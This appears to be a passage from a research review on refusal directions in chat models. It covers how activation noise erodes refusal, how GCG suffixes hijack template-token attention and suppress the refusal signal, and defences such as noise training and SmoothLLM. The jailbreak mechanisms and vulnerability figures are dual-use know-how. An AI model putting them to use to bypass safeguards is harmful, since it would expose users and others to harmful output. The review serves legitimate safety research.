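In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They compared sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One direction was enough for safety refusals, and three extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. Even five directions were not enough to control refusals of harmless questions that the models had been told to refuse.

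The single refusal direction is a reasonable summary of how models refuse harmful requests, at least for steering. It doesn't describe every refusal, so a noise experiment that counts all refusals together may mix signals that withstand different amounts of noise.

### Why refusal takes up so few directions

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the concentration to the opening words of refusals. In training data, they often begin the same way, for instance with "I'm sorry". Just before the reply starts, the model scores every possible first token by multiplying its last-layer activation $h$ with that token's output vector $w$. If the correct first token is $r$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to $h$ is

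$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives to token $k$. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If almost every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the activations of almost all harmful requests in the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration by the *stable rank* of a matrix $M$ that holds one vector per request. It is the summed squared length of all the vectors, divided by the part of that sum along the strongest direction:

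$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}.$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors are parallel. For the matrix that records which token each refusal should start with, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals with the most common opening. If 75% of refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1.33, and with four equally common openings it is 4. The stable rank of the activations may differ, because the model's predictions and layers can raise or lower it.

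Labunets tested the account in OLMo-2-1B. For each of several sets of 60 harmful prompts, the activations' deviations from the harmless average had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Labunets also trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, with each copy's refusals starting with one of between 1 and 16 different tokens, and compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the time. In copies with more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction disabled fewer refusals.

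The experiment covers one small model and uses harmless questions, so it doesn't show how much of the concentration in larger models comes from repeated openings. Other evidence also suggests that refusal training largely creates the direction. Labunets found that removing the harmful-minus-harmless direction had almost no effect in the base model, which rarely refused anyway, but disabled refusals after supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction and the finished model's refusal direction.

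A low stable rank can come from a strong signal rather than low variance. Suppose that every harmful request moves the activation by 10 in the same direction, and that individual differences add another 10, spread thinly over thousands of directions. Each contributes 100 to the total squared length, so the strongest direction holds about half the total and the stable rank is about 2. The separation is 10 and there is very little natural spread along the refusal direction, so isotropic noise would not easily hide the signal.

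Refusal can be concentrated in one direction and still be spread over many coordinates. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, argue that the refusal direction is partly aligned with the coordinate axes. In four models, 51–54% of the coordinates held 95% of the direction's squared length, and removing the direction from only those coordinates had most of the effect of removing it from all of them.

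The refusal direction's squared length is spread across coordinates much as a random direction's would be. In a random direction with Gaussian coordinates, the largest 55% of them hold 95% of the squared length. Siu and colleagues also rotated the refusal direction at random and found that removing the rotated version hardly affected refusal. This is weak evidence that the original was aligned with the axes, because a random rotation produces an unrelated direction, and removing that would have little effect either way. The refusal direction appears to draw on thousands of coordinates, so uniform and Gaussian noise should affect it almost equally.

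### Variance depends on the sample

The refusal direction can rank near the top of the spectrum in a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests but near the bottom in general text, because harmful requests are rare there.

In Reblitz-Richardson's results for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the split between refused and accepted requests is the main axis of variation at the token where the model is about to reply. Yet the refusal signal falls in the lowest tenth of a variance ranking at all four positions that carry it. The two results may differ because they were measured on different samples.

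The same ranking is the most direct evidence for premise 3. In OLMo-3-7B, the refusal direction ranked at percentile 0.0 for variance, while the corresponding direction in the base model ranked at percentile 37.4. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that training placed refusal in a direction that holds little of the model's variance.

That conclusion depends on the comparison group. The refusal direction was compared with random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, which favour the high-variance parts of the space. On average, each holds a share of the variance of roughly 1 divided by the participation ratio. Just before OLMo-3-7B replies, the participation ratio is 14.7, so a typical comparison direction holds about 7% of the variance. A direction chosen uniformly at random in the 4,096-dimensional space would hold 0.024% on average, about 280 times less. If the ranking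 used activations with a similar spectrum, the refusal direction could hold ten times this uniform average and still rank last. The percentile therefore shows that refusal is not among the dominant directions, but not that its variance is below average.

Pan and colleagues found that the main components of their trained model's activations did not predict refusal, while the components of the change that training made did. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measures the variance within groups of refused prompts. It reports that the leading component accounts for more of this variance among harmful requests than among harmless requests refused by mistake. That component is not necessarily the refusal direction, because the variance within one group does not include the difference between groups.

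Raw variance can also mislead when one coordinate dominates it. Reblitz-Richardson found that one coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and another held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.4% for the largest in OLMo-3-7B. In Qwen, all directions that avoid that coordinate share the remaining 41%, so refusal may look minor there only because one coordinate is so large.

No published study appears to report, for the same layer of a chat model, the refusal direction's position in the full spectrum of activations on general text, the separation, and the activation length. Premise 3 therefore remains untested for refusal in the form the popular argument relies on.

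### How large the separation is

A few studies report separations. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the average harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart on a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the user's instruction. Without noise, a cut-off midway between the two averages would misclassify about 0.6% of requests, but this doesn't tell us how large the separation is relative to the size of the activation. The harmfulness direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction read later, with a cosine of 0.16, so noise could damage one reading without damaging the other.

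*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* gives absolute figures for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, measured along the line between the model's two kinds of refusal. The average projection was +81.2 for harmful requests, −78.4 for questions about the model itself, and +2.9 for normal prompts (standard deviation 17.2). The harmful and normal averages are 78.3 apart along this line, so the full distance between them is at least 78.3.

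These numbers give a rough estimate of how much noise would make the reading unreliable. If harmful requests vary as much as normal ones, a midpoint cut-off misclassifies about 1% of them without noise. Raising the error to 10% would take noise with a standard deviation of 25 along the line. Noise of that size in each of the 3,584 coordinates of Gemma-2-9B's activations would have a total length of about 1,500. Whether that is large depends on how long the activations are at that layer.

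Absolute lengths can't be compared between models. To induce refusal, Joad and colleagues added a vector of length 100 to this layer of Gemma-2-9B, but one of length 2.5 was enough in Llama-3-8B. The useful quantity is the separation divided by the activation length. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and no natural spread within each group, this ratio alone determines the error at a given noise level:

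| Separation ÷ activation length | Error at $c = 0.75$ | Error at $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.001% | 0.07% |

These noise levels would barely affect a separation of a tenth of the activation's length, but would almost completely obscure one of a hundredth. The natural spread of activations adds to the errors in both cases.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured this ratio at every layer of models they had trained to refuse using three methods. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on example answers or preferences between answers, the ratio peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined. When the examples included reasoning about whether a request was safe, it rose gradually, without a sharp peak. In Gemma-2-9B, preference training produced the highest values in late layers. The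 most vulnerable layer may therefore depend on the training method, even if the architecture is the same.

*Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the activations for harmful and harmless requests move further apart in later layers, while activation norms grow roughly exponentially. A larger gap in a later layer gives no extra protection if the norms have grown faster than the gap.

*COSMIC* (2025) uses the cosine between harmful and harmless activations to find layers that separate them well, and reports unusually high similarity in Gemma-2-27B. But the separation can still be usable when the cosine is high. If the harmful and harmless averages have equal length and a cosine of $\kappa$, their separation divided by that length is $\sqrt{2(1-\kappa)}$. A cosine of 0.99 gives a ratio of 0.14, which is above the safest row of the table. The ratio falls to 0.05 only when the cosine reaches about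 0.9988.

### When a shared component looks like refusal

A component that all activations share can distort measurements along the refusal direction when researchers apply that direction to a new kind of input, though the component doesn't change the direction itself.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed refusal directions from text in models that accept images, then measured how activations from safe and unsafe images projected onto them. In Gemma3-4B, both kinds of image projected strongly onto the refusal side because the component common to all images happened to point that way. Amplifying each activation's projection at layer 10 made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe queries.

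D'Incà and colleagues estimated the common component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. After they subtracted this average, the activations for unsafe images moved towards those for the refused texts, and the activations for safe images moved towards those for the accepted texts. The separation score, the difference between the two groups' mean cosines with the refusal direction, rose in all three models they examined.

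Subtracting the shared component raises the score without adding information about safety. Suppose activations of length 100 have readings of 21 for unsafe images and 19 for safe ones. Their cosines are 0.21 and 0.19, a difference of 0.02. If the shared component accounts for 20 of each reading and most of the activation's length, subtracting it might leave vectors of length 20 with readings of +1 and −1. The cosines are then +0.05 and −0.05, a difference of 0.10. The score is five times higher, but the readings are still 2 apart.

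With a fixed cut-off at zero, the original readings of 21 and 19 would both count as refusal. Noise that shifts the average activation could produce the same kind of error.

### The objection that safety has no subspace of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety occupies separate directions. Their main evidence comes from the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights, then trained the aligned models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new weight changes in the alignment directions improved mathematics and increased harmfulness more than keeping equally large parts in random directions. The alignment directions thus seem to affect behaviour strongly in general.

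Removing those directions didn't isolate safety either. Training Qwen2.5-7B on data that was 20% harmful raised its mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a 1-to-5 scale. Deleting the part of the change that lay in the alignment directions reduced both increases. If harmfulness had its own directions, the researchers would have expected it to fall faster than mathematical ability.

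They also compared activations for 5,000 mathematics problems and two harmful sets of the same size. For each set, they found the directions that held most of the activations' squared length, then measured how much these directions overlapped between sets. Every pair of sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and in some models a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set.

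This comparison can't rule out a refusal direction. Suppose harmful requests have readings near +5 along some direction and harmless requests near −5. That direction is then the strongest for both groups, so their strongest directions overlap perfectly, even though a cut-off at zero easily separates the groups. Ponkshe and colleagues also took the activations from the last token the model generated, after it had already decided whether to refuse.

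The results on weights are more relevant to the popular argument, which assumes that noise can erase refusal while sparing other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy on moral judgement, which suggests that some models use overlapping directions for refusal and other abilities. In such a model, noise strong enough to erase refusal would probably damage other abilities too.

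## What random noise does to refusal

Adding random noise to a chat model's activations makes the model answer some harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Estimates of how often this happens range from about 4% of requests to almost half, even for the same model, because experimenters add the noise and judge the answers in different ways.

### One fixed vector for the whole conversation

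Korznikov and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. Without noise, the models complied with none of them. The researchers then added a fixed random vector at one layer and had another language model, Qwen3-8B, judge the answers. The judge counted an answer as harmful only if it gave harmful content that served the request. Repetitive or incoherent text counted as safe, so broken output couldn't inflate the rate. Human annotators checked 100 answers the judge labelled harmful and agreed with 94. They didn't check answers labelled safe, so the judge may also have missed some harmful ones.

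Korznikov and colleagues first compared noise levels and layers on a single request for bomb-making instructions, using 1,000 random vectors. In Falcon3-7B, compliance peaked at 3% when the relative noise level $c$ was 0.75, then fell as the text became incoherent. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 18% at $c = 2$. Noise did the most damage at layer 16 of Llama's 32 and much less in the late layers.

For the full set of requests, Korznikov and colleagues chose noise levels that hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time at $c = 0.75$, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8% of the time at $c = 0.5$, averaged over all requests and 1,000 vectors. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm to 13% for fraud. They summarise the overall effect as a rise from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

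### Fresh noise at every step

Gu and colleagues took 100 requests from another collection, AdvBench, and tested every layer of each model separately. At each generation step, they added fresh noise at $c = 1$ to the activation the model used to produce the next token. At the worst layer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 41% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 45%, though both models almost never gave them without noise.

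They also report a much higher "any layer" score, 96% for Llama and 89% for Qwen. A request counts towards this score if noise at any one of the layers produces a harmful answer. The model therefore gets 32 chances to fail on each request in Llama's case, and 28 in Qwen's. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $L$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

If failures at different layers were independent, a failure rate of 9.6% per layer would produce Llama's 96%, and 7.6% would produce Qwen's 89%. In practice, the same requests tend to fail at several layers, so the average rate per layer is probably higher. Even so, the any-layer score greatly overstates the effect of noise at a single layer.

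Judging errors accumulate in the same way. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 100 answers. Gu and colleagues don't say how many of its errors were safe answers labelled as harmful. If it mislabelled one safe answer in ten, independently each time, 97% of requests would have at least one such error in 32 runs.

Picking the worst layer also inflates the result, though by less. With 100 requests, a measured rate of around a third has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. If the true rate were 33% at all 32 layers, the highest of the 32 measurements would typically be about 43%.

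The result also depends on the random draw. When Gu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with three random seeds, the worst-layer rates were 42%, 56% and 65%. Their main results use the first seed, so the 41% reported there may underestimate what this procedure usually produces.

### Why the results differ tenfold

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One fixed vector per run | Fresh at every generation step |
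| Tokens affected | Prompt and reply, except special tokens | Last prompt token, then each reply token |
| Layer | Middle | Each in turn, worst reported |
| $c$ | 0.75 (Llama), 0.5 (Qwen) | About 1 |
| Judge | Qwen3-8B, 94% of "harmful" labels correct | QwQ-32B, 79% of all labels correct |
| Harmful compliance without noise | 0% | Very low |
| With noise, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 41% |
| With noise, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8% | 45% |

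The higher noise level explains only part of the gap. Suppose that Llama's activations have length 100, that a single linear reading decides refusal, and that all harmful requests lie equally far from the cut-off. A failure rate of 4.6% at $c = 0.75$ then implies a distance of about 2 units, which would give a failure rate of about 10% at $c = 1$.

Fresh noise at each token probably accounts for much of the rest. If each draw had a 10% chance of pushing the reading across the cut-off, almost every 50-token reply would have at least one misread token. The measured failure rate is well below 100%, so one misread token is evidently not enough to produce a harmful answer. Repeated draws still seem to matter, because Gu and colleagues found that failure rates rose with the length of the reply. The noisy model's next-token probabilities also moved steadily further from the clean model's as the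 reply went on.

The remaining difference could come from the judges, the request sets or the choice of the worst layer. To separate these causes, someone would have to test both kinds of noise on the same requests, at the same layer and noise level, with the same judge.

A third experiment also found that noise weakens refusal. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models. They report that harmful output rose by up to 27% and that deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. The 27% is a maximum over several models, so it is more comparable to a worst-layer score than to an average like 4.6%.

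### Testing the single-direction calculation

In the earlier example, the average harmful and harmless requests were 10 units apart on a single refusal reading, and noise at $c = 0.75$ made the model misclassify 1.6% of harmful requests. A single reading could also produce the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues measured, if the separation were about 4% of the activation's length instead of 10%.

The single-request tests are also compatible with one reading. Llama's 18% compliance rate at $c = 2$ would put the bomb-making request 2.9 units from the cut-off. At that distance, the calculation predicts 0.7% compliance at $c = 0.75$. Even when Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with directions from a sparse autoencoder, which did slightly more harm than random ones, it complied only 1% of the time at that level. The agreement is approximate because incoherent answers count as safe, which lowers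 the measured rate at high noise levels.

Modest differences in distance from the cut-off can produce large differences in failure rate between categories. A failure rate of 13% at $c = 0.75$ corresponds to a distance of 1.3 units, and a rate of 0.1% to 3.6 units. Fraud requests could therefore fail 130 times as often as requests for sexual content just by being a little over a third as far from the cut-off.

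A single reading is a weaker explanation of which vectors cause which failures. A fixed vector shifts the reading by the same amount for every request. About half of all random vectors shift it towards refusal, and these should produce no harmful answers, because the models already refused everything without noise. In the other half, any vector that makes the model answer a request far from the cut-off should also make it answer all the closer ones.

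The results don't follow this pattern. Most random vectors produced harmful answers to more than one request, although under this pattern half would have produced none. A vector that worked on a request in one category was hardly more likely than other vectors to work on a request in another. The autoencoder directions behaved similarly. The most harmful one worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and those that worked on the most resistant categories were only slightly more likely to work on the easier ones.

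With 387 of 1,000 random vectors, Llama gave harmful answers to at least five requests. If every vector independently had a 4.6% chance of producing a harmful answer to each request, about 490 would reach five. The lower count suggests that failures are somewhat concentrated in a smaller number of vectors. In Qwen, 313 vectors reached five, close to the 330 expected from independent chances of 3.8%. By contrast, if a single reading decided refusal and all requests were equally far from the cut-off, a few vectors would produce harmful answers to every request and the rest to none.

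One linear reading can therefore reproduce the average failure rate, but not how failures are spread across vectors and requests. Whether a vector causes a harmful answer seems to depend on how it interacts with the particular request.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction matter?

Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether harmful vectors simply point away from refusal. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.027 between a refusal direction and the 30 autoencoder directions that produced the most harmful answers, and concluded that overlap with the refusal direction can't be the main cause. They didn't report this test for random vectors.

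Small cosines with the refusal direction are weaker evidence than they seem. At $c = 0.75$, a vector in the running example has length 75, so a cosine of 0.027 shifts the refusal reading by about 2 units, enough to reach the cut-off implied by the 4.6% failure rate. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with any given direction, and the linear calculation already includes this.

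The signs of the cosines are more informative. If these directions worked by lowering the refusal reading, their cosines should all have the same sign. Of the seven individual values that Korznikov and colleagues list, four are positive and three negative. The direction that worked on the most requests has a cosine of just 0.005, which gives a shift of 0.4 units. (All seven values are smaller in size than the reported average, so that average may be of absolute values.)

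Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, that overlap does matter. They used vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, each computed by difference-in-means on pairs of answers, one showing the trait and one not. They added the vectors to six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how the share of harmful answers changed.

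Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction increased harmful answers, and vectors that pointed towards it reduced them. For plainly worded requests, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on harmful answers ranged from −0.78 to −0.96 across the six models. But each correlation is based on only nine vectors, and all the models were tested on the same nine traits, so the six results are not independent.

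To test whether the overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the model. For plain requests, this shrank the average change in the share of harmful answers by only 6% to 25%, depending on the model, which suggests that the component was not wholly responsible. In Qwen2.5-7B, the change fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

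Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect. Refusal may depend on other directions that the rest of the vector still disturbs, or later layers may turn a perpendicular disturbance into a change along the refusal direction. A third possibility is that vectors that oppose refusal share other properties, such as a general tendency to make the model agree. Their overlap with the refusal direction would then predict the effect well without causing most of it.

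The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their vectors differ greatly in overlap. In Li and colleagues' linear fit for Qwen2.5-7B, a trait vector with a cosine of −0.3 would raise the rate of harmful answers by about 8 percentage points per unit of steering strength. A random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.017 in either direction, which would change the rate by less than half a point. Overlap can therefore explain much of the difference in effect among trait vectors but very little of it among random ones.

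### Why some noise gets through

The rescaling that follows the noise probably doesn't explain the loss of refusal by itself. It shrinks the clean part of the activation, which could push readings below a fixed cut-off, but the amount of shrinkage is nearly the same for all vectors of equal length. Korznikov and colleagues always had the model pick its most probable next token, so the same request and vector always gave the same answer. If shrinkage alone decided the outcome, nearly all of the 1,000 vectors would have had the same effect on the bomb-making request, but at $c = 2$ only 18% of them produced a harmful answer.

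Shrinkage could still bring a request close enough to the cut-off for a small random shift to push it across. Neither they nor Gu and colleagues tried rescaling the activations without adding noise, which would show whether this happens.

Korznikov and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that noise disrupts the computation that determines whether the model refuses. They base this on their finding that early and middle layers are more vulnerable. Gu and colleagues similarly found that, on requests where noise had already overcome refusal, the most vulnerable layer was the 17th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 14th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 9th of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

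This would explain why different vectors work on different requests. To refuse to write a scam email, the model must recognise that the email is meant to deceive, and to refuse a malware request, it must recognise what the program does. A given noise vector could interfere with one of these steps but not the other, before either result reaches a shared refusal signal.

The layer results alone don't establish this. Noise in a late layer has fewer layers left to spread through, and it affects the choice of words more directly. If it makes the text incoherent, the judge counts the answer as safe, so late layers could look robust partly because noise there ruins the answer before it can become harmful.

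Refusal may also depend on several directions. If the model had to read all of them correctly in order to refuse, refusal would fail more often. If different requests relied on different directions, that would explain why vectors rarely work across categories. But the eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues tested had similar effects, which suggests a shared mechanism at a later stage.

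Finally, some requests are probably closer to the boundary than others. This explains the differences between categories well, since requests for fake reviews or persuasive emails resemble ordinary writing tasks, but not why a vector that works on one borderline request often fails on another.

The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Requests near the refusal boundary are easier to push across, and which vector pushes a request across depends on how the model processes that request. A perturbation can also damage the information that should activate the shared refusal direction while leaving the direction itself intact.

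### Lost refusals and new ones

Noise may stop a model from refusing a request by keeping it from recognising what the user asked. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* gives direct evidence of this. In two versions of the Ouro model, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, the prompt enters a loop of layers once, and each pass works on the output of the previous one. The researchers added Gaussian noise only to the prompt's token embeddings. Their formula applies the noise to the whole prompt, although the main text mentions only the last token.

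Refusals hardly changed at low noise levels. The larger Ouro model refused 66% of prompts from three safety collections without noise, 67% at $c = 1$ and 57% at $c = 2$. The smaller model's refusal rate fell more, from 73% without noise to 25% at $c = 2$. At $c = 4$, both models almost stopped refusing, but their output was mostly broken text or unrelated to the prompt.

At $c = 2$, the researchers read the 135 answers from the two models and their two reasoning-trained variants that no longer refused but still seemed to be on topic. Only 25 complied with the harmful request. Another 51 answered a different, harmless request, often because the model had misread a word. A further 25, all from the smaller model, began reasoning about the request but reached the length limit before giving an answer. In each of the four models, harmful answers made up at most 4% of all answers to the safety prompts.

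Counting missing refusals would therefore have greatly exaggerated the danger. The reading covered only answers without a refusal phrase, so it could have missed answers that apologised and then complied. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with an autoencoder direction, some answers began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content.

At $c = 2$, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 42% in the smaller reasoning-trained variant and from 21% to either 59% or 82% in the larger one. The paper's table and main text give different final figures for the larger variant.

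At least part of this rise may come from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched for refusal phrases in the first 400 characters of each answer. Without noise, these variants almost always started with a long passage of reasoning, so a refusal could come too late to be counted. At $c = 2$, the variants mostly skipped the reasoning, so any refusal would have appeared near the start.

Noise can also remove some refusals and create others without changing the overall rate. Huginn, another looped model, starts from a random state and receives the prompt again on every pass. The researchers added the noise to that starting state. At $c = 33$ and $c = 50$, 14 of 90 refusals disappeared and 15 of 1,260 other answers became refusals, so the refusal rate stayed at 7%. Huginn tolerates such large noise because the prompt is left untouched and because it was trained to recover from random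 starting states.

### Training with perturbed layers

A model can also learn to refuse under noise. Gu and colleagues collected cases in which noise had turned a safe answer into a harmful one and recorded the layer responsible. They then added random noise at that layer while training the model, for only 20 steps, to give its original safe answer. To limit the damage to other abilities, they averaged the new weights with the old ones, weighting the new ones as heavily as possible without lowering accuracy on a test of common-sense questions by more than 5 percentage points.

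On cases held back from training, the worst-layer rate of harmful answers fell in all three instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Before | After | Weight given to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 13% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 30% | 0.1 |

The gain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may be small because the averaging kept only a tenth of the change from training. The worst layer also moved in every model, for example from the 14th to the 19th in Qwen. The rates in the table compare each model's worst layer before training with its worst layer afterwards, so training reduced the weakness as well as moving it.

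These results are consistent with the finding by Shahani and colleagues that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection. Ordinary safety training uses clean activations and doesn't directly reward refusing when those activations are disturbed. Gu and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of noise, so their experiment doesn't show whether the protection extends to other kinds, such as a fixed vector added to every token.

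## Why adversarial suffixes fail under noise

Random noise makes chat models answer some plainly worded harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. But if the request carries an adversarial suffix, noise usually stops the attack from producing a harmful answer.

### What a suffix does at the start of the answer

Most research on suffixes concerns Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix. Chat models wrap the user's message in a template, so a few fixed formatting tokens come between the suffix and the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that GCG suffixes act mainly through these template tokens.

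Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked attention to other groups. Attention to the template tokens mattered even when the researchers had already written the start of a compliant answer for the model. Copying the template tokens' attention outputs from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

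To measure how strongly a suffix dominates, they looked at the total attention output $y$ at the last template token and the part of it, $y_{\text{suffix}}$, that comes from the suffix:

$$\text{dominance} = \frac{y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot y}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks. In one example, the harmful instruction's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

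The attack also changes the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes suppress the refusal direction, and Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that semantic jailbreaks do too. In three chat models, successful attacks of both kinds moved activations away from refusal much more than chance would predict. Resetting the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests sharply reduced attack success.

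That reset might cause refusal regardless of what the attack had done, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. The reset does show, however, that the attacks leave the later steps of refusal working.

Yu and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length to see which did most to make a compliant answer more likely than a refusal. The refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the top, and the researchers concluded that these directions approximate the worst possible perturbation. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because in 4,096 dimensions the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst direction. If the response is linear, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would usually outrank all 99.

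In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) measured the suppression in individual features. Adding a suffix reduced the activation of refusal features by 72% in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Llama-3.1-8B. They used suffixes made of readable framing phrases, with words such as "satirical", because they had found GCG ineffective on these models. Their result is therefore better evidence about semantic jailbreaks than about nonsense strings.

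If a suffix only masks refusal, weakening the suffix should bring refusal back. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on the attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens. They shrank the 1% of contributions with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma-2-2B, 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

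### Two possible reasons for fragility

An adversarial suffix may fail under noise because it succeeds by only a narrow margin. According to *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), the original GCG algorithm stops at the first successful suffix, or after 500 steps if it finds none. It therefore doesn't keep searching for a suffix that succeeds by a wider margin.

In the running example, noise at $c = 0.75$ shifts a reading by about 1.17, and an average harmful request has a reading 5 above the refusal cut-off. Suppose a suffix lowers that reading by 5.5, to 0.5 below the cut-off. Noise then moves it back above the cut-off in 33% of draws, whereas it moves the reading of the request without the suffix below the cut-off in only about one draw in 100,000.

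A thin margin explains only part of why the attacks fail. Noise with an average of zero moves a linear reading up as often as down, so it would defeat at most half of the attacks. In the experiments below it defeats far more, so it must also weaken the suffix's push of 5.5, moving the reading back towards 5.

An adversarial suffix could fail under noise if it depends on all its tokens acting together. For example, if each of 20 tokens independently survives the noise with probability 0.9, the whole suffix survives with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. Ordinary sentences are less fragile because several words often convey the same meaning.

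*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) measured how many tokens a suffix can do without. During the search, it gave each token an adjustable weight and removed tokens whose weights fell too low, unless this made the attack worse. On average, it removed only 4% of the tokens from 20-token GCG suffixes and 7.5% from 30-token ones, although one 30-token suffix shrank to 18. In most cases, over 83% of tokens had a high impact. But the search could adjust the remaining tokens after each removal, so these figures don't show how many tokens a finished suffix can lose.

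The two arguments also combine, because a thinner margin makes each token more important. If 20 tokens contribute equally to the push of 5.5, each supplies 0.275. With one token lost, the reading stays just below the cut-off, but with two lost it rises back above. If each token survives with probability 0.9, this attack still works 39% of the time, compared with 12% if every token is essential.

Suffixes probably succeed by widely varying margins. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised each suffix for a single request, yet most worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. Suffixes that work on many requests may have some margin to spare on their original request. To test the first argument directly, a researcher could save a suffix at its first success, continue the search, and compare how much noise the saved and final versions tolerate.

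### Changing a suffix's characters

Researchers first turned this fragility into a defence by adding noise to the text itself. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed characters in GCG suffixes that worked on the open chat models Vicuna and Llama 2. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut attack success below 1%. The main text reports this result for inserting characters and for replacing a continuous block, while a figure caption reports it for replacing scattered characters.

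Their defence, SmoothLLM, adapts *randomised smoothing*, a technique that runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. SmoothLLM changes random characters throughout each copy of the prompt, since it doesn't know where a suffix might be. It then generates an answer to each copy, checks which answers are harmful, and returns a random answer from the majority group. The defence succeeds if at least half of the $n$ copies resist the attack. If each copy resists independently with probability $r$, the chance of this is

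$$\sum_{j \ge n/2} \frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\; r^{j}\,(1-r)^{n-j}.$$

If an attack has an 80% chance of failing on each noisy copy, a vote over ten copies resists it 99.4% of the time, but if that chance is 40%, the vote resists it only 37% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the attack usually fails on a single noisy copy.

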